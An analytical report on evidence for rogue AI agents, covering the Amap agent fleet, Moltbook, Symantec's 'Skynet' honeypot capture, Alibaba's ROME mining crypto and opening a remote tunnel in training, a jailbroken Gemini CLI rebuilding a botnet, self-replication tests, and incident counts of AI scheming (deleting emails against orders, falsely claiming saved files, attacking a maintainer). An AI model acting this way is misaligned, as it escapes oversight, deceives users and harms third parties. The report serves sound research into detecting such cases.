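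On 4 October, Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on agents that were trying to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents were looking for the entrances people used at places such as Chengdu Zoo. Swarmchasers called them a "fleet" because it saw no sign that they communicated with each other. The agents were still running, and one of them soon used the word "fleet" too, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*.

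The searchers then added text to their page, hidden from human readers, that invited agents to write to an inbox. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the text falsely claimed the service had already helped other agents. Messages began arriving on 7 October. Traces left after the searchers published their report may reflect what agents had read in it, which makes those traces less reliable for linking a sighting to a known swarm.

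The replies were a further reason to distrust the names agents give themselves. Some of the agents said they were Claude, Anthropic's model, and 211 of their earlier requests had a "claude" label. The searchers thought it more likely that the agents had received instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. Hy3, a model made by the Chinese company Tencent, answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts when the searchers asked what it was, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026).

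### Telling agents from people on Moltbook

People can pose as agents too. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and became famous when accounts claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and posted anti-human manifestos. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers traced the site's supposed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent.

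Li tested whether the timing of posts could separate agents acting by themselves from agents that a person had prompted. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which disturbs the rhythm. Li measured the irregularity of each account's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

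An account whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25.

| Score | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The method needs at least five posts from an account, so it covered only 18% of the 55,932 accounts in the data. Li also traced six themes that had spread widely, including the religion and the manifestos. None started with an account in the autonomous group.

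A security breach tested the method. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with an attentive human operator came back first. However, Li also found that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous, which Li attributes to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection. The two results cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations contradict each other.

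The shutdown can also distort the score. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have 20 four-hour gaps in the data and one 44-hour gap caused by the shutdown. Unless the analyst leaves out the long gap, the agent scores 1.44 and counts as human-influenced, although nobody changed its schedule.

Li compared the timing groups with the wording of posts and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts, and found no significant association with either. Li takes this to mean that the three signals measure different things. It also means that neither wording nor account characteristics support the timing result.

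Regular timing is better evidence of a schedule than of autonomy. A person can write a message and leave a script to post it, and Li found that four accounts, apparently running on scripts, produced about a third of all comments. An agent responding to events can also act irregularly, as one did when it noticed the DseWiki moderator's deletions. The wiki agents worked in timed rounds with no four-hour cycle, so Li's thresholds could easily misclassify them. The method is most useful where investigators already know what schedule an agent should follow.

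### Records that could settle a sighting

Volunteers could not attribute most of the new finds because they could see only the posts, not who was running the agents that wrote them. Three kinds of record could provide that information.

| Record | Moves a sighting up if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| The website's server logs | The posts came from the same addresses as the known swarm, at matching times | The posts came from a person's ordinary browsing session |
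| The cloud provider's customer records | The developer rented the machines | An unrelated customer rented them |
| The developer's statement | The developer matches the posts to its own logs | The developer shows that its agents were doing something else |

Evidence that a sighting came from outside one developer's swarm doesn't rule out an AI agent. For example, if an unrelated customer rented the machines, the sighting shouldn't be attributed to OpenAI's swarm, but it could still be someone else's agent.

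These records are hard to get. The owners of several obscure sites did not respond to Reuters, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki stored only edits longer than 64 characters, so the shorter ones are lost. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public information could not rule out access to sensitive data.

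OpenAI said it was reviewing agent activity in order of severity, though it was also examining "spam-like activity" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). A minor sighting may therefore stay unconfirmed simply because it is minor. If serious incidents get most of the checks, they will make up most of the confirmed tier.

A developer that finds nothing in its own records may also have missed something. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and reported three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the AI agent doing the search had missed.

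In the Amap case, the sighting's classification moved up as better evidence arrived. The agents sent results to online inboxes, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 inboxes the searchers could read came from Tencent's cloud service. The sixteenth came from Iraq and looked like the work of a person, so the searchers excluded it. One request reached its inbox a second after the inbox was set up and 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere public. At that point, only the computing environment that had created the inbox had the address. Unlike a username, that timing would be very hard for an imitator to reproduce.

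Even so, the attribution remained preliminary. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) points out that anyone can rent Tencent's servers and that no record included the model's name. An intermediary server's name did suggest Tencent's own Hunyuan models, but whoever runs such a server chooses its name.

Tencent then acknowledged the activity. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, it said the agents were part of its evaluations of other developers' models and did not run on Hunyuan. If that is true, the searchers found the right operator but leaned towards the wrong model in their first report. Tencent's admission is credible for the same reason as OpenAI's, but its denial about Hunyuan is weaker evidence.

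### More searching, more finds

Most of what volunteers found in September had happened months earlier. A chart of finds by date of discovery would show almost nothing before 4 September and a steep rise afterwards, because that is when people started looking (a change in ascertainment). Charting the same finds by date of activity would put many of them between May and July.

New search methods had a similar effect. Zenity found its 1,000 messages by following one idea about where agents might have hidden text, so it could find only messages hidden in that kind of place. Majid and colleagues used public data to add the CDC and the Mayo Clinic, within 48 hours, to the list of organisations whose websites agents had probed.

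The apparent start date of the activity also changed. Collusion.wiki dates the agents' first attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May. Zenity found tests from the beginning of May, and Majid and colleagues investigated activity reported from March onwards. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, gives June. The dates differ partly because the sources count different behaviour. The earliest known trace shows only that the activity had started by then, and it may have begun earlier.

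Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases, including those nobody found, by comparing two lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is the product of their lengths divided by the number of entries they share. Suppose 12 sites appeared both on CivAI's list of 18 and on Nightingale's list of 23. The estimate would be 18 × 23 ÷ 12, or about 35 sites. But the searchers started from the same published data and looked for similar fingerprints, so their lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, which would make the estimate too low. It would also leave out any sites that none of their methods could detect.

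Watching one source consistently over time gives a better trend. The Amap agents used urlquery.net, a security service that publishes a record of each web address it scans. Searchers found 238 of the agents' scans there from 28 September to 3 October, and 1,810 on 4 October alone. The same public log covers all seven days, so the rise reflects what the agents did. It doesn't show that there were more agents, since a few fast ones could have produced it. The start date again depends on which scans are counted. The log also has a single Amap scan from 25 August that the searchers did not link to the fleet, and counting it would move the start 34 days earlier.

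Even a constant watch finds agents only if they use the places being watched. Fetterman notes that OpenAI's swarm was visible because it improvised with public services, and that attackers who run swarms of agents mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which leaves fewer public traces. A fall in sightings could therefore mean that agents have moved to places volunteers cannot search.

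## The Skynet campaign, Alibaba's ROME and self-copying tests: evidence of self-funding and persistence

Volunteers searching public websites can find only the agents that leave traces there. Security companies also use decoys, computers that look like easy targets and record whatever contacts them. In the summer of 2026, one of Symantec's decoys received a full set of instructions for an AI agent. The agent would run on stolen computing power and install cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn digital coins by doing calculations on someone's computer. Earlier, in December 2025, developers working with the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud service described how their experimental agent, ROME, had started mining cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to.

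Whether both agents funded themselves, as they first appear to have done, depends on who obtained the resources and how those resources were used. Persistence depends instead on what kept running after someone tried to stop it.

### What Symantec's decoy recorded

The decoy looked like an AI service open to anyone on the internet. The people behind an attack tool sent it their full working prompt, apparently expecting a live model to carry it out, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). In the prompt, they told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. They included about 74 tool definitions, which describe actions a model can request. The operators called this mode "Skynet", the name of the hostile AI in the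 *Terminator* films.

A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string described only as a command to run. The string contained a script that would have installed mining software. The decoy stored both requests without running them.

An agent of this kind consists of a model that decides what to do and a program that passes the model's decisions to the tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Symantec's researchers describe the stolen model as the planner, while the tool's own modules scan, attack and mine. In both exchanges the decoy stood in for the model, so no real model answered and no agent ran. Symantec therefore has direct evidence of what the operators wanted an agent to do, but no direct evidence of an agent doing it.

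| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone wrote instructions for up to 100,000 unsupervised steps | The decoy recorded them |
| Someone sent the decoy a script that installs a miner | The decoy recorded the script |
| The same people sent both requests | Inference from the timing and the shared aim |
| The tool can keep itself supplied with computing power | Inference from the tools it lists |
| An agent broke into a system or mined coins | None published |

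News coverage blurred the distinction between the last two rows. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent deployed miners, but the other accounts do not support this. It also notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims the tool had compromised. *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, on the Russian technology site iXBT Live, reports, citing The Register, that the researchers had no evidence of the tool's use in real large-scale attacks.

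The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed AI services or trying out stolen keys, so the total is of very little use for estimating how many Skynet agents existed.

### Could the tool have funded itself?

Symantec wrote that the built-in tools for finding leaked keys and open services "point to a design meant to sustain itself". This reasoning is sound, within limits. An agent running on one stolen model could find access to a second, and continue on that one when the first model's owner noticed and cut it off. It would then be obtaining its own computing power, which is self-funding, and it would have survived an attempt to stop it, which is persistence.

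But a design shows only what the operators hoped for. A stolen model might refuse the instructions, lose track of its goal after a few hundred steps, or find nothing worth stealing. If each step took ten seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), 100,000 steps would take more than eleven days, and the agent would need working access to a model throughout.

If a person steals a key and gives it to an agent, the person has funded the agent. To conclude that the agent funded itself, investigators would need a log showing that it found the second service during its own run and then moved its own work there. Mining income is a separate matter because the coins go to whoever controls the wallet, and none of the accounts describes an agent that could spend them.

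According to Infosecurity Magazine, the instructions included reinfecting compromised systems, which would put a miner back on a victim's machine after somebody had cleaned it. That makes the mining software persistent, but the agent that ordered the reinfection could have stopped running in the meantime.

### The same sighting without the instructions

If Symantec had not captured the prompt, the evidence would have been split among people with no reason to share it. The owner of a hijacked AI service would have seen a large bill, and the owner of an infected server would have found a miner. Each could reasonably have reported an ordinary crime, and nobody would have reported an AI agent.

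Large bills have other causes. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated several thefts of AI access in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million in total. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) also describes underground shops that resell stolen access, so a million calls to a stolen account could come from hundreds of paying customers typing questions.

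The miner would have been no better as evidence of a rogue agent, because human criminals run miners too. The research team Black Lotus Labs discovered PoeLLM, malware that has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, many of them running AI services. It mines cryptocurrency and uses each infected server to look for others to infect. It spreads by itself on stolen computing power, as a rogue agent might, but the researchers attribute it to an Italian-speaking criminal who seems to want money (Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026)).

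An investigator could still have looked for signs of a language model in the attacker's behaviour. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that looked for such signs over about three months. It planted text that a language model might obey and an ordinary script would ignore, and it measured response times, which can help separate models from people. It flagged eight potential AI agents among 8,130,731 hacking attempts.

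The test flagged eight attempts, about one in a million, so even a tiny error rate matters. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million, it would have produced about eight false alarms. Most of the eight can be real only if the test's specificity was well above 99.9999%. That may be achievable, because an ordinary script cannot follow an instruction in English. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a language model was involved, not whether anyone was directing it.

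The captured prompt showed that the tool relied on an AI model and that people had written its instructions. If an investigator had recognised the model without seeing the prompt, the sighting would have looked more like a rogue agent, because the AI was spreading on stolen power with no visible operator.

Similar evidence revealed the people behind two other cases. The security company Zenity used a decoy to catch someone directing Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, at a French shopping site from hijacked infrastructure. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the agent was instructed to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Google found a server whose agents turned newly published software fixes into working attacks without anyone operating them, but a configuration file on the server contained comments in Russian about what the keys were for.

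A prompt is better evidence of who wrote it than of who controls the agent later. If police had arrested the Skynet operators after an agent's tenth step, the agent might have carried on with the remaining 99,990, and a decoy that received the agent's prompt the next day would have recorded the same text.

### How Alibaba's firewall exposed ROME

ROME's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They ran it in sandboxes on Alibaba's cloud and expected it to stay inside them. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations early one morning. Something on the training servers was probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

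The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured server or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had not been instructed to mine, and it did not need to mine to complete any of its tasks.

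The developers found that the agent had diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address.

The match between the firewall records and the training logs is good evidence against an outside intruder, who would have had no obvious reason to act only while the agent was running code. It is also better evidence than a firewall alert alone, because the firewall recorded traffic but not its cause, and the training logs add a record of what the agent did.

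The published account does not identify a wallet or who controlled the outside address, and it gives no sum, duration or number of affected runs. It also does not reproduce the agent's commands, so readers cannot check how deliberately the agent chose to mine.

One innocent explanation is that the agent installed a software package with a miner hidden inside. The developers built their programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. Even then, the agent would have "started the steps" that led to mining. The combination of mining, network probing and remote access does not rule this out, because ordinary malware such as PoeLLM does all three. The developers interpret the behaviour as a side effect of training, and their interpretation deserves some weight because they had the full logs. If they published the commands from a single episode, others could test that interpretation.

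The violations recurred over several runs. A simpler explanation than persistence is that the developers kept starting new episodes with the same model, and the model kept doing similar things. As with the message boards at OpenAI, there was no sign that an individual agent had survived. The remote-access connection could in principle have helped an agent escape shutdown, but the paper does not report that it did.

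### Why diverted computing power is different from self-funding

ROME ran on Alibaba's machines, at Alibaba's expense, before, during and after the mining. The mining used Alibaba's computing power and raised the cost of training but, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing to keep the agent running. To fund itself, ROME would have needed a wallet it could spend from and would have had to use the coins to pay for a server or access to a model.

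A simple ratio separates the two:

self-funded share = running costs the agent met with resources it obtained itself ÷ all its running costs

On the published evidence, ROME met none of its own costs, regardless of how much cryptocurrency it mined. For an agent like Skynet, the share depends on details that the decoy could not record. Suppose an agent uses $1,000 worth of a stolen model in a month, and its operators rent a $50 server to run its tools. Although the victim's bill is the same either way, the agent met about 95% of its costs if it found the model itself, and none if the operators found the model and pointed the agent at it.

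An agent that pays a high share of its costs can still depend on its operators. If they stop paying the $50, the server goes offline and the agent stops, unless it can also replace the server. A criterion for self-funding should therefore require the agent to cover everything it cannot run without. An agent with a large income would not meet it if a person still paid one essential bill.

An agent that hijacks a machine for ten minutes has stolen computing power, but it has hardly shown that it can support itself. Investigators could require that the agent paid for, or stole, at least one full billing period of computing power beyond what its operator had supplied. Any threshold is arbitrary, but it should stay the same from year to year.

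### Does an abandoned agent have an operator?

A developer could publish free software for an agent that sells small services online and pays for its own hosting. Thousands of people might download it, and one of them might start a copy, give it some money and a hosting account, and then lose interest. The agent would keep earning money and paying for its hosting.

The person who launched that copy was its operator at the start. The developer is not its operator, just as a company that publishes spreadsheet software does not do its customers' bookkeeping. Whether the copy still has an operator depends on what has happened since the launch.

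| What happened to the owner | Can the owner stop the agent? | Is there an operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the password but never looks | Yes | Yes |
| Lost the password, but the hosting company will accept proof of ownership | Yes, with help | Yes, unless the request fails |
| Died, and the heirs do not know about the agent | The heirs could, if they knew | Disputed |
| Deliberately destroyed every means of control | No | No |

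The first owner is careless, but the agent is not rogue. The third case raises the same problem as OpenAI's delay in noticing the Hugging Face attack. A definition could treat the heirs as operators because they are entitled to act, or it could require that someone knows about the agent. Requiring this would produce more cases, though one phone call would resolve many of them.

A hosting company can nearly always switch off a server, and its contract usually allows it to. If that made the company an operator, no agent on a rented server could be rogue, and the definition would exclude most of the agents people worry about. It makes more sense to reserve "operator" for the owner, or for anyone who has taken over the owner's role, and to treat the hosting company as a party that can end a case once it knows about it.

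Investigators could record the last date when someone is known to have directed the agent or been able to stop it. An analyst could then apply either rule to the same file, much as Nova Scotia regraded its Lyme cases from stored laboratory results.

An abandoned agent may also look self-funded when it isn't. If the owner left $600 in its wallet and it costs $100 a month, it will run for six months without earning anything. An old credit card that renews automatically could keep it going for years. Its continued operation is evidence of self-funding only after the owner's money would have run out.

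Abandonment does not show persistence either. An abandoned agent could fully meet the criterion for self-funding, but its persistence would remain untested if nobody had tried to shut it down.

### When an agent restores something other than itself

In March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" was controlling eight computers in a dental clinic when security software began blocking his connection. He gave one short instruction to Gemini CLI, an AI agent from Google that works through text commands. The agent set up a new control server, worked through several faults without his help and completed the initial move in six minutes. It later confirmed that all eight computers had reconnected. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that TrendAI researchers who studied the logs attributed all the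 coding and 90% of the fault-finding to the AI.

The logs show that a person ordered the operation's move to another server and that the AI agent, which did nearly all the work, restored his control over the clinic's computers. He held more than 200 sessions with the agent in about a month. The agent itself was never at risk. Somebody watching only the network would have seen the operation disappear and return on another server within minutes, which looks like persistence.

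A restart or a change of control server is not enough to identify an agent, because both also occur with malware that has no AI. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* examines mining malware that spreads through AI servers and checks every 15 minutes whether it is still running. If an administrator stops the malware but leaves the check in place, it restarts within 15 minutes. PoeLLM's operator has changed the address of its control server 11 times since April, and the infected machines find the new address on their own.

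The Gemini case also shows that an agent needs both its saved files and access to a model to keep operating. Three text files, about 5 KB in all, held what a new session needed to rebuild the criminal's operation on another server. The files are easy to copy, but if Google had closed his account, he would have needed access to another model to use them. If an agent that runs on a company's closed model copies its instructions and notes to a hundred machines, the company can still stop all of them by refusing their requests, provided it can recognise them.

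### What self-copying tests measure

An agent with access to its own model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can try to copy those as well. Pan, Dai, Fan and Yang of Fudan University in Shanghai tested this in 2024 in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They built agents on two models whose weights anyone can download and told the agents to copy themselves. An attempt counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end.

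| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |

The intervals, calculated for this report, are wide because each model had only ten attempts. They overlap, so the test is weak evidence that one model was better than the other. The researchers also reported that the agents could copy themselves to avoid shutdown, and could set up chains in which one copy made the next.

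The conditions favoured the agents. The researchers supplied the goal, the software and hardware powerful enough to run the model, and no defender was trying to remove the copies. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find and pay for such hardware, or steal it, and then keep it. Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose copying works 90% of the time, and an agent has a 10% chance at each of three further steps: getting a suitable machine, keeping it supplied with money or power, and escaping removal. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is

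0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100.

Raising the copying rate to 100% would barely change these odds. But swarms can be large. If 1,000 agents each made one independent attempt at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59%. The three 10% figures are invented, and the attempts would not be independent, because agents that share a model would tend to fail in the same places. Still, a low chance per agent is not very reassuring when a developer launches tens of thousands of them.

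Models have improved considerably since 2024, and current agents would probably do better at copying, but a higher score would still only measure capability. Similarly, a laboratory that grows a bacterium on a steel surface learns something about how the disease might spread without showing that anyone has it. The tests make it more plausible that a rogue agent could exist, so they should slightly raise the starting odds for someone grading a sighting, but they don't help decide which sighting is real.

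### Records that could prove self-funding or persistence

Nearly every record that could support either criterion has an innocent explanation.

| Record | What would support self-funding | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment trail | The agent's income reaches a wallet it controls, and the wallet pays for its server | The owner filled the wallet in advance, or makes the payments |
| Hosting account | A log shows the agent opening and paying for the account | A person opened it, or an old card renews automatically |
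| Bill for stolen AI access | The agent found the access and moved its own work there | Criminals stole the access and resold it to people |
| Mining traffic | The coins later pay for the agent's model or server | Ordinary mining malware, or mining that pays somebody else |

| Record | What would support persistence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after removal | The agent resumes its earlier work after a documented attempt to remove it, through steps it took itself | A scheduled task restarts it, or an administrator restores a backup |
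| Copy on a second machine | The agent made the copy, which keeps running when the first machine is off | The hosting software adds machines automatically when demand rises |
| Activity after a shutdown | Logs show the same agent still running | The developer launched new agents, or the shutdown missed some |
| Move to a new server | The agent started the move without a request | A person ordered it, as bandcampro did |

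A scheduled restart is evidence of persistence if the agent set it up to survive removal, but not if a person scheduled it. The entry in the system's task list looks the same in both cases, so an administrator can distinguish them only by checking the record of who created it.

Many of the innocent explanations involve a person who has the same access as the agent. A payment proves that someone used the wallet's key, but the owner may also have a copy. Investigators can better distinguish the two by matching independent records, as the ROME team did with its firewall and training logs. If the agent's log shows it deciding to renew a server at 14:02, and the hosting company receives the money at 14:03, a hidden human payer becomes much less likely. One match could be a coincidence or a forgery, so repeated matches over several months would be far more convincing.

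Responders can easily destroy these records by accident. A hosting company that discovers an unknown agent attacking other people's computers should stop it at once rather than wait to see whether it pays next month's bill. But wiping the server also erases the agent's logs, its wallet and the list of tasks that would show how it planned to return. The company can avoid most of this loss by disconnecting the machine and copying its disk before erasing anything.

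## The Loss of Control Observatory and the OECD incident monitor: counting without certainty tiers

In late August 2026, news outlets reported that cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control had almost doubled in a month. The count came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory's researchers look for complaints on the social network X, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news articles. Neither project sorts its entries into suspected, probable and confirmed cases, so a partial screenshot can count the same as a company's public admission.

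### How the Observatory finds its incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts cases of scheming from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the intentions of an AI system's user or developer. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only the conflict or only the concealment. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and a coding assistant twice claimed to have saved files it had never written to disk. Such behaviour is unauthorised agent activity at most, because the user could still shut the program down.

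| Step | What the researchers did | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collected posts on X that mention AI, include a word for scheming or alarm, and have an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | Had a cheap language model discard posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 score each post from 0 to 9, and kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
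| Merging | Combined posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The researchers told the model to keep borderline posts in the first screening but made the later scoring stricter. A post without a transcript or screenshot should score 0, and a post scores 5 only if scheming is more plausible than a mundane explanation, such as a simple error. A score of 5 still allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

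The scores rise with the seriousness of the behaviour as well as the strength of the evidence. A single unwanted action gets a 6 even if it is perfectly documented, while an 8 requires more severe or more clearly strategic behaviour. An analyst therefore can't relabel scores of 5 as suspected and scores of 7 as confirmed.

Only one incident scored 8. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer described the episode publicly, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't call for such an attack. The evidence therefore came from two people on opposite sides of the event. For most posts, the only evidence is one user's word and an image that a person could have edited.

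### How well did the researchers check the scores?

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and the researchers compared their scores with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement of the nine models with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

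This is good evidence that the model reads posts much as an expert would. But it doesn't help much in estimating how many of the 698 incidents are true cases, because the experts saw the same posts as the model and had no independent record of what happened. They also chose the 52 posts to include clear examples and clear non-examples, whereas fewer than one in 200 screened posts passed the scoring.

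If the model wrongly passed one screened post in 1,000, it would have let in about 180 of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect errors that rare. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, the true error rate could still have been as high as 5.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), or about 10,000 of the screened posts.

A better check would be to draw 200 of the 895 posts at random, ask the users for their full logs, and count how many posts the logs confirm. The confirmed share would directly estimate the positive predictive value. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting users when the data will be used for purposes that need more certainty, and they investigated the background of some incidents themselves.

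### Merging posts and dating incidents

The researchers merged posts with similar wording, and then posts about the same product and type of action within 60 days. This removed 197 surplus posts, 111 of them about one viral story, the email deletion. Without merging, that story's 112 posts would have been 13% of the total.

The process could also count one event as several incidents. Software had grouped five posts about data that the coding agent Replit had deleted, and a review then separated them into five incidents. The posts appear to concern only two events, since the paper describes one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a second deletion, and a third as a round-up of several agents' mistakes.

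One of those events also happened outside the period. The deleted database held records on more than 1,200 executives, which matches an incident that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) dates to July 2025. The Observatory's first post about it came three months later, on 21 October. A few such errors would barely affect the total, but they show that the Observatory's curve follows the dates of posts, which can be months after the events.

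### The 4.9-fold rise

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or from 2.0 to 10.0 a day. The rise could simply reflect more posting about AI, so the researchers compared it with two baselines from X.

| Measure | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7 times |
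| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents grew much faster than either kind of post. Incidents per screened post rose 2.9-fold (4.9 divided by 1.7). The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. Controlling for both kinds of post reduced this to about 27% a month, calculated from their rounded coefficient. More posting may therefore explain a substantial part of the growth, but not all of it.

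These comparisons show that general chatter about AI did not produce the whole rise, but they don't rule out changes in what people post. Suppose that in October most complaints came from people chatting with a bot, and that by March more came from programmers whose agents display a log of every command. Those programmers can easily take a screenshot that scores 5. The share of posts that count as incidents would then rise even if the agents behaved as before.

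The baselines also don't measure how much people used agents. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents on Moltbook, came out in November 2025, and several developers released new coding models before March. If people ran five times as many agents in the last month as in the first, a fivefold rise in incidents would mean no change in the risk per session. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and say that calculating a true rate would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. The 183,420 figure can't serve as that denominator because it counts only posts that matched a search for problems.

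### What happened by July and August?

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July, up 94% from 158 in June. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives 338 for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
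| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's figure was almost twice June's but no higher than the figure for the month to 12 March, so the series can accurately be described as nearly doubling in a month or as flat since early spring.

The total supports the same conclusion. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news item, puts the Observatory's running total at 1,664 by 9 August. Accounts differ on whether that covers 2026 alone or everything since the project began. Either way, the average between 13 March and 9 August was between 6.4 and 9.0 incidents a day, below the 10.0 of the preceding month. So the rate probably dipped in spring and recovered in July.

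The count also depends on which dates it covers. The 30 days to 7 August contain 32 more incidents than the 31 days of July, so the first week of August must have had 32 more than the first eight days of July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers in July, and people who had read about it may have watched their own agents more closely and been more willing to post what they saw.

Comparing July with March assumes that the method stayed the same, but the press accounts leave that uncertain. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes a count based on users' reports on X, as in the paper. The Insider says the analysts also used companies' reports. If they added a source between March and July, the earlier method would have missed some of the later incidents.

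Smaller changes could also affect the count. The search terms include the names of AI products, so a fixed list gradually misses new products, but updating it brings in posts that the old list would have missed. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with another model could also change which incidents reach the threshold, since the nine models tested varied widely in their agreement with the experts. Because 516 incidents scored exactly at the threshold, a model that scored slightly lower could remove most of them. The Observatory could measure this effect through double classification, with the old and new models, instead of officials, scoring the same month of posts.

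### Incident or hazard: the OECD's distinction

The OECD's monitor draws on news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then classifies each event as an AI incident, an AI hazard, or something else, such as an update on an earlier incident.

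Under the OECD's definitions, an event is an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. OECD (2025) classified an article about AI in nuclear command as a hazard because experts were warning of a catastrophe that had not occurred, though no AI system had done anything. A hazard is therefore closer to a source of risk, such as a contaminated well, than to a suspected case of disease.

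The distinction between hazards and incidents therefore concerns harm, not certainty. An agent that pays for its own server for six months, resists removal and hurts nobody could be classed as a hazard, even with complete logs of what it did. A newspaper story about an agent that destroyed a company's files could be classed as an incident, even if the company later found that an employee had done it.

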